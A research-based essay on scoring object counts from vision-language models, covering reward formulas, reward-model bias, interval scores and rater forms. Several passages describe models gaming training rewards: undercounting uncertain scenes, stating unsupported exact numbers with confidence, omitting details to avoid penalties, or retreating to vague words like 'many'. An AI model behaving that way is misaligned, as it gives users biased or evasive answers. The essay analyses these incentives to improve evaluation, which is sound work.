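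Li and colleagues found that training reduced the size of a model's errors more than it increased the number of exact answers. They trained a 9B model on 7,000 questions about technical drawings and tested it on photographs from FSC-147. Its average error fell from 27.1 to 19.5, but its exact-match accuracy rose only from 15.0% to 16.8%. On drone photographs of car parks, its error fell from 19.5 to 12.0 and its accuracy rose from 2.6% to 5.6%.

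Partial credit may not be the cause, because the same training also rewarded the model for locating each object and for agreeing with its own counts of four enlarged sections of the image. Removing the location reward lowered accuracy on the drawings from 54.3% to 52.4%, and removing the enlarged sections lowered it to 50.3%. Li and colleagues do not report results for a version without partial credit.

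An all-or-nothing reward can also work. In *High-Resolution Visual Reasoning via Multi-Turn Grounding-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model had to point at each object before giving a total. Rewarding only correct totals produced scores of 81.0 and 35.0 on two measures, and adding a reward for pointing correctly produced 81.9 and 34.9. The model learned to point accurately even when only the total was rewarded.

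### A reason to guess low

A graded reward also affects which number a model should choose when it is unsure of the count. Suppose a blurred photograph shows either 20 or 40 birds, with equal chance. Under the CrowdVLM-R1 formula, the midpoint of 30 earns 0 if there are 20 birds and 1.25 if there are 40, an average of 0.63. The best answer is 21, which earns 1.45 if there are 20 birds and 1.03 if there are 40, an average of 1.24.

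A model rewarded for nearly right counts could learn to undercount uncertain scenes even if its perception were unbiased. An error of ten birds counts twice as much when it is divided by a true count of 20 as when it is divided by 40, and a guess of 21 is just close enough to 40 to avoid the cut-off.

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) divides the error by the smaller of the answer and the true value, so answering 20 when the true count is 40 is as bad as answering 40 when it is 20. If the reward fell steadily with that error, the best answer for the blurred birds would be 28.

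When the range of possible counts is narrower, the graded reward has little effect on which number the model chooses. In the photograph of the quay, any count from 27 to 34 is defensible. If all eight are equally likely to be the reference count, "30" and "31" each earn an average of 96% of the maximum reward under the CrowdVLM-R1 formula, compared with 12.5% under exact match. The graded reward therefore avoids penalising a model heavily for a harmless difference, but it still trains the model to output one exact number and cannot reward "27 to 34".

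### Rewarding a range as well

Liu and colleagues added such a reward. Their model writes its reasoning, then a range, then a single count. The range gets no reward if it excludes the reference count. Otherwise, its reward is the average of the rewards its two endpoints would get as answers, so a narrow range gets more than a wide one.

The visible count in the street photograph is 13 or 14. A range of 13 to 14 earns about 0.95 whichever number the annotators stored. A range of 13 to 13 earns 1 if they stored 13 and 0 if they stored 14. If both are equally likely, the narrower range averages 0.5, so a model earns more on average by reporting both possible counts.

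The team tested several weights for this part of the reward. With the 3B model, a weight of 0.2 lowered the average error on the test images from 5.62 to 5.48. A weight of 1 raised it to 5.68 and produced more very large errors, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model fitting the range at the expense of the final count. In one example with a reference count of 14 blue glass balls, the trained model gave a range of 10 to 20 and answered 15, while the model with the CrowdVLM-R1 reward answered 8.

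These results measure the final counts, so they do not show how often the ranges contained the reference count. The final answer is still a single number, so a user who sees only "15" gets no benefit from the range that came before it.

### When raters choose between two answers

Captions and conversations rarely come with a reference count, so developers often use raters instead. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to predict these choices. In a common version, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is:

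*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If 70% of raters prefer "31 people" to "27 to 34 people", the reward model learns to score the exact number 0.85 higher. Reinforcement learning then makes exact numbers more likely. The reward model can apply the same preference to new photographs, including ones where the model made up the exact number.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate one with hedges. Measurements from text-only models partly support this. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements and only 0.82 to statements with words that strengthen certainty. These words were also slightly more common in answers that human raters had rejected than in those they had chosen. The paper concludes that raters don't favour expressions of certainty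 but do penalise expressions of doubt.

This distinction matters for numbers because a plain statement such as "31 people" can claim more than the picture supports, yet contain no boast or hedge for a rater to penalise.

Reward models show a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty, and that a correction method reduced the problem. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favoured answers with a high confidence score attached. Applying these results to counts in photographs is only an inference. Raters may not treat "about 30" like "perhaps 30", because "about" does not always express doubt.

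Raters' preferences also depend on the situation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may prefer cautious answers when safety is at stake and dislike them in casual conversation. A rater might want "31 people" in a holiday caption but a range in a report on an overloaded boat. If the rating form doesn't specify how the count will be used, the reward model learns a mix of both preferences.

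### Fewer mistakes and fewer details

Raters can also teach a model to avoid giving numbers. Suppose they deduct a point for every number they can't confirm and award nothing for a correct one. A caption without numbers then never loses a point. The model can learn to leave out "31 people", but also "about 30 people" and perhaps even "three dogs".

The closest measurements concern which objects a caption names, not the counts it reports. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four versions that other teams had trained to reduce hallucinations, using preferences between answers. Each model described the same 500 photographs.

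| Model | Object mentions that were wrong | Objects in the images that captions named | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 |

All four trained versions made fewer mistakes but also named fewer of the objects present. Their captions stayed fairly long, so checking length alone would not have revealed the omissions. None of the four improved significantly on a measure that combines correct mentions with omissions.

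To measure how much of the improvement came from saying less, Lee ended the original model's captions earlier, until they named the same share of objects as each trained version's captions. This reproduced 61% to 86% of the reduction in wrong mentions for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, and 58% to 74% on another 500 photographs. The remaining improvement suggests that training also made the models somewhat more accurate, especially RLAIF-V.

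Making those three versions write more recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost objects. At least 94% of the extra object mentions repeated something already in the caption. If the same is true of numbers, a developer could not restore lost ones by asking for a longer caption.

Methods that don't retrain a model can also cause such losses. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six that reduce hallucinations while the model is answering. Lower hallucination rates generally came with fewer correctly named objects, though two methods largely avoided this loss in one of the tests.

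The loss may also be avoidable in training. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports fewer hallucinations with equal or better caption quality when people have written reference captions for the images. Such captions can show what a model has left out, whereas a rater who only marks mistakes does not reward the model for including more. Whether this would preserve numbers depends on whether the reference captions contain them.

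### Why "many" beats "about 30"

A reward for truth alone also favours vague answers. Suppose raters give one point to any true statement about the people on the quay, and accept "many people" for any count from 27 to 34. If the eight counts are equally likely, the average rewards are:

| Claim | Average reward |
|---|---|
| "31 people" | 0.125 |
| "about 30 people", allowing 10% | 0.875 |
| "many people" | 1 |

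"About 30 people" is much more useful than "many people", but it fails when the count is 34. In a group that contains both claims, "many people" never gets the lower reward and sometimes gets the higher one. Repeated training would gradually make "many people" more common, even though no rater had ever said that they preferred it.

Asking for a confidence level is one way to discourage guessing without encouraging vague words. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a language model give an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

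reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

For the quay, a model that answers "31" with 100% confidence scores −0.75 on average, while the same answer with 12.5% confidence scores about 0.02. The model scores higher by stating its uncertainty accurately, but a reader who sees "31 people, 12.5% confident" still doesn't know whether the other likely counts are 30 and 32 or 10 and 100.

### The interval score

The interval score rewards a range for being both narrow and right. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) traces it to a 1972 paper by Winkler, and Gneiting and Raftery discussed it in 2007 as part of a general theory of scoring forecasts. For a range from *l* to *u*, the penalty is:

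score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × *d*

Here *d* is the distance between the true value and the nearest end of the range, or 0 if the range contains the true value. A lower score is better. The developer chooses *α*, the share of ranges that may miss. If ranges should contain the true value 80% of the time, *α* is 0.2 and each object by which a range misses adds 10 points to the score.

Suppose somebody had counted the people as they left the quay and found that there were 29 in the picture:

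| Claim | Width | Distance outside the range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "31" | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| "30 to 32" | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| "27 to 34" | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| "5 to 500" | 495 | 0 | 495 |

The exact number scores badly because it is wrong, and "5 to 500" scores far worse because the range is so wide. "Many people" gives no lower or upper limit, so a model can't use it to get a good score.

The score also doesn't reward a model for exaggerating or hiding its uncertainty. Raising the upper end of the range by one person adds 1 point to the penalty, but removes 10 points if the true count is above the old limit. This lowers the expected penalty when the chance of a higher count is more than 10%. If all counts from 27 to 34 are equally likely, the chance of 34 is 12.5%, so it is worth extending the range from 33 to 34. Extending it to 35 would only add to the penalty.

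But the calculation needs a true value. A weather forecaster can check a range for tomorrow's temperature against a thermometer the next day. If a photograph is the only record of the people on the quay, however, nobody will ever learn how many were there.

Using the reference count instead changes what the model learns. If annotators recorded 16 for one copy of a photograph and 20 for another, a range of 16 to 20 scores well even if both annotators missed several objects. If some annotators count toddlers and mannequins and others don't, the model learns a range that covers both groups' counts. A scene count may also have no upper limit, as in "13 people or more", which makes the range infinitely wide.

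Developers could train a model on images with known counts, such as computer-generated scenes, and then use it on real crowds. Some evidence suggests that models already have information they could use to give a range. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) noticed that models often hesitated to give exact counts when objects were hidden, blurred or densely packed. They therefore asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contained a given number of objects, for every number from 0 to 100. The model answered "yes" to a narrow group of numbers in simple scenes and to a wider, less stable group in harder ones. The width of the group might reflect real uncertainty about the count, but it could also come partly from a tendency to answer "yes" when the picture is unclear.

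## How should a rater score a count that the image leaves open?

Developers need human answers to compare against before they can reward a model for a well-chosen range. Most rating forms ask for a single number, though a few give raters more freedom.

### Forms that accept more than one answer

GeckoNum, the benchmark in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, tests whether image generators draw the number of objects that a user requests. Its 25 raters received training, and five of them looked at each picture and typed an answer to a question such as "How many coconuts are in the image?" They did not see the user's request, so the requested number could not influence their counts. The instructions told them what to type in different situations:

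| Situation | What to type |
|---|---|
| The number is clear | That number |
| The picture includes half an object | A decimal, such as 2.5 |
| An exact number is hard to give | A range, such as 2-5 |
| There are more than ten objects | 10+ |
| Some objects are clearly in the foreground and others in the background | Two numbers, such as "2, 5" |

One of the example pictures contains two coconut halves. The picture shows three coconuts if the halves come from the same coconut and four if they come from different ones, so the correct response is "3-4".

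Processing the answers removed much of this detail. The researchers replaced each range with its average, rounded up to a whole number, so "3-4" became 4. They changed "10+" to 11 and kept only the foreground number when a rater gave two. The most common of the five processed answers then became the label.

When an image generator was asked for one manatee, the five raters counted 1.5, 1.5, 1, 2 and 1 in its picture. Rounding up turned these counts into 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the label was 2 and the generator failed, although only one rater had reported two manatees. When the request was for one cinnamon stick, the raters counted 2, 2, 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and the label was again 2, although one rater had reported none.

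All five raters agreed on 77.5% of the counting questions, at least four agreed on 87.9% and at least three on 96.5%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.865. The task was fairly easy, because users never requested more than ten objects. Raters also typed "10+" for any larger number, so if one rater saw 12 objects and another saw 40, their answers would have matched.

A simpler form asks only whether the number is right. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025), five annotators decided whether at least one of four generated images had the correct count. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 on a similar scale, though the task differs too much from GeckoNum's for a direct comparison. A right-or-wrong form also hides why people disagreed, which GeckoNum's numbers sometimes show. For one picture of fried eggs, the answers were 4,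 0, 4, 4 and 0. When the researchers asked about such pictures, some raters explained that they considered a fried egg a dish. A sentence in the instructions about whether to count fried eggs as eggs could have prevented this disagreement.

GeckoNum uses a separate form for quantity words. Raters chose the sentence that best described a picture, for example that a vase held no flowers, only a few or many. The instructions told them to answer quickly and estimate rather than count each object. The researchers then collected counts for the same pictures. The most common choice was always "only a few" for three to seven objects and "many" for more than ten. But the most common choice hides borderline cases. For one vase, two raters chose "many", two chose "only a few" and one chose "no flowers".

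### Counting in bins

Snapshot Serengeti, a volunteer project, avoids exact numbers for large groups by using bins. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015), in *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*, describe how volunteers identified and counted animals in photographs from 225 automatic cameras in Tanzania. They could choose any number from 1 to 10, "11–50" or "51+". The project took the median of their answers for each species, and experts checked a sample:

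| Experts' count | Volunteers chose the same bin | Volunteers were within one bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 50.7% | 89.7% |
| 8 | 28.6% | 65.3% |
| 10 | 18.5% | 70.4% |
| 11–50 | 71.3% | 77.6% |
| 51+ | 43.8% | 93.8% |

Overall, 76.4% of the volunteers' counts matched the experts' and 93.0% were within one bin. Agreement fell steadily as counts rose to ten, then rose sharply in the next bin, 11–50, because it covers 40 numbers. A wide bin saves volunteers from claiming a precision they don't have, but it is a poor tool for checking a model. If a photograph shows 12 wildebeest and the volunteers chose "11–50", their answer rules out a claim of ten but not a claim of 45, which is much further off.

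The form had no "I don't know" option. In an earlier trial, volunteers had chosen that option too often, and those answers gave no information about which animal was present. Without it, some unsure volunteers selected "nothing here" instead, so the raw data mixes doubtful pictures with empty ones. Anyone who adds a way to express doubt therefore has to discourage people from overusing it.

### More than one right answer

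Asking more raters for a single number does not show whether each of them would also accept a different one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call an item indeterminate if a rater could reasonably give it more than one rating. They compare a "forced choice" form, which makes the rater pick one option, with a "response set" form, which asks for every option that could reasonably apply.

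Suppose ten people count the street photograph, where the visible count is 13 or 14, and five answer 13 and five answer 14. All ten may consider both numbers defensible and have picked one at random. Or five may be certain of 13 and the other five certain of 14, in which case somebody has probably made a mistake or misread the counting rule. The forced-choice answers are the same in both cases, but the response sets would differ.

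Guerdan and colleagues prove that even unlimited forced-choice ratings can't recover this information unless the form tells raters how to answer when several options fit. A yes/no form would need a third option, such as "maybe", with an instruction to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In simulations from an early version of the work, one rating per item on such a form was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three ratings per item on a form without the extra option.

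The choice of rating form also affected results with real models. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. The tasks covered properties such as relevance, factuality and toxicity, and the method applies to forms with a fixed list of options, so its use for counts in photographs needs to be tested separately.

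Guerdan and colleagues trace indeterminacy to missing context and incomplete definitions. Both problems arise in counting, as in the fried eggs example. A photograph can also lack the evidence needed to settle a count, as with the smudge at the end of the street.

### A procedure for scoring the claim

No published form deals with all of these problems. The following procedure combines existing forms with research on human counting, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

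1. Write down what counts as one object, and whether to include objects that are completely hidden.
2. Have raters count before they see the model's number.
3. Have each rater record the lowest and highest count they could defend.
4. Classify the model's claim as exact, rounded, a range or vague.
5. Compare the numbers that the claim allows with the admissible range.
6. Record whether the claim is true separately from how precise it is.

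The counting rule has to come first because a better picture doesn't always settle what to count. In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026), people outlining objects in underwater scenes disagreed, even in clear water, about whether touching or overlapping objects were one object and about which objects were worth outlining. But a rule can't settle every count. *NumBench* (2026), a test of image generators, used two counting rules and found that neither gave exact answers for visually ambiguous scenes. Human agreement also weakened above 50 objects, so the benchmark treats its results in that range as a stress test.

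Counting before seeing the claim protects raters from being influenced by its number. They should put a dot on every object they are sure about and a question mark on every doubtful one. The dots give the lowest defensible count, and adding the question marks gives the highest. If the question is about the scene count and nothing in the picture limits how many objects could be hidden, raters should record that there is no upper limit.

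A project can combine several raters' ranges by keeping each count that at least half of them include. This adapts a method that Guerdan and colleagues use for response sets. For example, if two raters record 13 to 14 and a third records 14 to 15, the combined range is 13 to 14, because only one rater included 15.

Classifying the claim shows which numbers it allows. "Twelve people" allows 12, and "10 to 15 people" allows six numbers. For "about", the project has to choose an allowance, such as 10% with a minimum of one object. It also has to decide how to treat a plain round number. Most people in Katzir and Ariel's experiments took "30" to mean exactly 30, so treating it as exact is a reasonable default. The comparison then has three possible results:

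| Numbers the claim allows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every count in the admissible range | True |
| Some of those counts but not all | Unsettled |
| None of those counts | False |

An "unsettled" claim stays in the results, unlike the "unknown" sentences that HalDec-Bench leaves out. Words such as "several" don't refer to a definite set of numbers, so raters should say whether the word fits the picture, and the project should record the share of raters who accept it.

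The project can measure precision by comparing how many numbers the claim allows with how many the admissible range contains. If the range is 13 to 14, "13 people" is too precise, "13 or 14 people" matches the evidence, and "10 to 20 people" is looser than necessary. Without a separate record of precision, "some people" would score as well as "13 or 14 people".

The people who use the ratings can then decide what to do with unsettled claims. A developer who wants to stop a model from inventing exact numbers could count them as failures, while someone building a photo search tool could accept them. Guerdan and colleagues make a similar argument about toxic comments, where a moderator might prefer to remove any comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading.

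### Getting a margin from the raters' spread

Many datasets already contain several people's counts but no ranges or marks. In that case, a project can use the differences between the counts to set a margin. Massih, Cosatto and Min (2026), in *SQuID*, did this for questions about satellite images, such as how many buildings one shows. Ten people answered each of 12 counting questions. For each question, the team calculated the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

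MAD = median of |*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*|

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is one person's count and *m* is the median of all ten. Dividing the MAD by *m* gives the spread as a share of the count, and the average share over the 12 questions was 0.19. For a reference count *C*, the margin is:

margin = max(1, 0.19 × *C*)

The team rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the accepted range is 3 to 5 for a reference count of 4 and 11 to 17 for a reference count of 14.

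This margin rejects many human answers. By definition, about half of the answers to a question differ from the median by at least the MAD. Rounding outwards widens the accepted ranges, but on the full set of 50 questions that people answered, which also covered areas and distances, only 62.6% of individual answers fell within them. A model that scored 62.6% there would do as well as a typical annotator. If people's counts follow a normal curve, the margin would have to be about 2.9 times as wide, or 55% of the count, to accept 95% of them. Anyone who says their margin reflects human disagreement should therefore also report what share of human counts it accepts.

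Medical researchers faced a similar problem when two people counted the malaria parasites on a blood slide. Alexander, Schellenberg and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing agreement between malaria slide density readings*, reject both a fixed percentage, which is too strict for small counts, and a fixed difference, which is too strict for large ones. They propose comparing square roots instead:

|√*x*<sub>1</sub> − √*x*<sub>2</sub>| ≤ *r*

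This rule allows larger absolute differences but smaller percentage differences as the counts increase. The table compares it with a 10% margin and the one in *SQuID*. The limit of *r* = 0.5 is only an illustration, chosen to be close to the 10% margin at a count of 100.

| Reference count | 10% margin | *SQuID* | Square roots, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 6 |
| 14 | 13 to 15 | 11 to 17 | 11 to 17 |
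| 100 | 90 to 110 | 81 to 119 | 91 to 110 |
| 400 | 360 to 440 | 324 to 476 | 381 to 420 |

Alexander and colleagues calculated that if paired readings differed only by chance, 95% of pairs would differ by no more than 1.39 on the square-root scale. In 1,564 pairs of readings from Tanzania, the actual range was −5.3 to 4.7. The 1.39 doesn't apply to photographs, because it assumes that the two readers looked at different parts of the slide, and raters look at the same picture. But a project could find its own *r* in the same way, by having pairs of people count a sample of its images and measuring how much their counts differ.

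Whether the margin should be a fixed percentage of the count depends on the task. *Reader technique as a source of variability in determining malaria parasite density* found that microscopists' readings varied less, relative to their average, as parasites became more common. When people glance at dots, the spread stays at roughly the same percentage of the average. Disagreement also varies between projects. Mondal and colleagues had two experienced annotators count objects in 600 edited images, and they agreed on 92% of the images overall and 85% of the hard ones. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, two people agreed on 74% of pictures made from requests for 2 to 8 objects and only 52% of those made from requests for 12 to 30. Accepting differences of up to 10% raised these figures to just 75% and 59%. If one person's count had been the reference, the other's would have fallen outside a 10%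 margin for a quarter of the pictures made from the smaller requests.

A fixed percentage can also be too loose. Suppose a photograph shows an empty hall with 12 rows of ten chairs, all in plain view. Careful raters will agree on 120, but the margin in *SQuID* would accept anything from 97 to 143, so a model could miss two rows and still pass. Similarly, a minimum margin of one makes sense for blurred buildings but not for two dogs on a lawn. Recording a lowest and highest count avoids both problems, because the two numbers would match at 120 for the chairs and at two for the dogs.

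A project that has to rely on a margin can report results at several margins to show how much the choice matters, as Zhang and colleagues did for cells in microscope images. A margin can also help decide when to get another count. *Development of standardized laboratory methods and quality processes* describes a malaria vaccine trial in which two microscopists read every slide. A third read it if only one of them had found parasites, or if their readings were too far apart. When both readings were above 400 parasites per microlitre, that meant one was more than twice the other, and when either was 400 or lower, it meant one was more than ten times the other. By contrast, *Same Layout, Different Count* used a third count after any difference, which costs more and may add little when several numbers are defensible.

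### Do ranges excuse careless raters?

A rater who doesn't want to count could write "5 to 50" for every crowd. Hardly any claim would then be false, and the rater would never seem wrong. Snapshot Serengeti's experience with "I don't know" suggests this is a realistic worry.

The scoring rule partly limits the damage from an unnecessarily wide range. A claim is scored as true only if it allows every count in the range, so widening the range doesn't make an exact number true. For a picture of about 12 people, a range of "5 to 50" would leave "twelve", "about a dozen" and "thirty" all unsettled. This makes it easy to spot a rater who leaves far more claims unsettled than others looking at the same pictures.

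Marks make a wide range harder to justify. A rater who records 11 to 13 has to show 11 dots and two question marks, and a colleague can check each one. A rater who records 5 to 50 would need 45 question marks. Marking every object becomes impractical for a flock of hundreds. The rater might then mark a few tiles and estimate the rest, but should note on the form that the range is an estimate.

Audit images provide a more direct check. The project mixes in images with known counts, without telling raters which they are, and measures how often each rater's ranges contain the known count and how wide those ranges are. The interval score could combine these two measures. Known counts can come from computer-generated scenes or from several careful counts of one photograph. In *Method and precision in estimation of dolphin school size*, Gilpatrick had three readers independently count the dolphins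 in aerial photographs of 48 schools and used the average as the "true" size.

The audit images need to be as crowded as the ordinary ones. *Accuracy and precision of dolphin group size estimates* compared observers' estimates with counts from photographs. On average, observers underestimated groups of 25 by less than 1%, groups of 50 by 16%, groups of 100 by 27% and groups of 500 by 47%. An audit using only groups of 25 would have found almost no bias.

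Finally, the form can require raters to give a reason for any range wider than, say, two numbers. They might report that objects are hidden, too small, cut off by the frame or not clearly covered by the counting rule. The last reason is especially useful because it shows where the project's instructions need improving. Raters may choose a reason without much thought, so this works best alongside marks and audit images.

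### One photograph, six claims

Suppose a photograph shows a café terrace with 11 people in plain view. Two more figures are partly hidden behind a parasol and could be people or coats hanging on chairs. The rule is to count every real person who is at least partly visible. Five raters, who haven't seen the model's claim, give best counts of 11, 12, 12, 13 and 15.

Their marks show that the person who counted 11 left out both doubtful figures, the two who counted 12 included one each, and the person who counted 13 included both. The person who counted 15 also marked two reflections in the café window, which the rule excludes. Removing those gives 13, so the admissible range is 11 to 13.

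The spread of the original counts happens to give the same result. The median is 12, and the five counts differ from it by 1, 0, 0, 1 and 3. The median of these differences, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 1, so a margin of one MAD accepts 11 to 13. But this calculation always treats an isolated high count as unusual, even when it is right. If the fifth rater had instead found two people in a dark doorway whom everyone else had missed, 13 people would be certain and the range would be 13 to 15. "Twelve people" would then be false, even though 12 was the median and the most common answer.

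The scores below for the six claims use a range of 11 to 13, a 10% margin for "about," and a reference count of 12 for exact match.

| Claim | Numbers it allows | Truth | Precision | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "five people" | 5 | False, 6 too low | Too precise | Wrong |
| "twelve people" | 12 | Unsettled | Too precise | Right |
| "about a dozen people" | 11 to 13 | True | Matches the evidence | Right if the program reads "a dozen" as 12 |
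| "10 to 15 people" | 10 to 15 | True | Looser than necessary | Wrong |
| "several people" | No definite limits | Share of raters who accept it | Loose | No number to compare |
| "thirty people" | 30 | False, 17 too high | Too precise | Wrong |

Exact match gives "twelve people" full marks, although the photograph can't confirm that count. It marks "10 to 15 people" wrong, whether the program takes the first number or the last, so this true statement scores the same as "thirty people". The score for "twelve" also depends on how the project combined the counts. The median is 12, but the average is 12.6, which rounds to 13 and would make "twelve" wrong.

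"Five people" is false as a headcount. If the caption had mentioned five people at the front table, the rater would need to count that table and score the claim against a separate range.

"Several" is the hardest of the six to score. GeckoNum's raters preferred "many" to "only a few" for more than ten objects, but neither GeckoNum nor VAQUUM tested "several", so the project has to ask its own raters. If three of the five accept the word, the record should show 60%, with a note that "several" gives the reader much less information than "about a dozen".

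### Which steps have evidence behind them?

The experiments with dots indirectly support hiding the model's number from raters. GeckoNum hid the users' requests from its raters but didn't include a comparison group who could see them. Penguin Watch shows that volunteers' marks are useful for producing totals, but it is unknown whether marks also lead people to give better ranges.

Response sets have the strongest evidence, but that evidence comes from choosing AI judges for other kinds of task. Massih and colleagues show in *SQuID* that a project can calculate a margin from human disagreement and use it to score models. Their margin for counts comes from only 12 questions about images in which each pixel covers a metre of ground, but they also applied it to sharper images, where people might disagree less.

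Nobody appears to have tested whether requiring a reason makes ranges narrower, or whether models become more useful when developers reward truth and precision separately. The procedure takes longer than typing one number, and no study has measured how much longer. A small trial could start by measuring how consistently raters give a lowest and highest count. If two raters agree on those limits less often than they agree on a single number, the extra work may not make scores more reliable.
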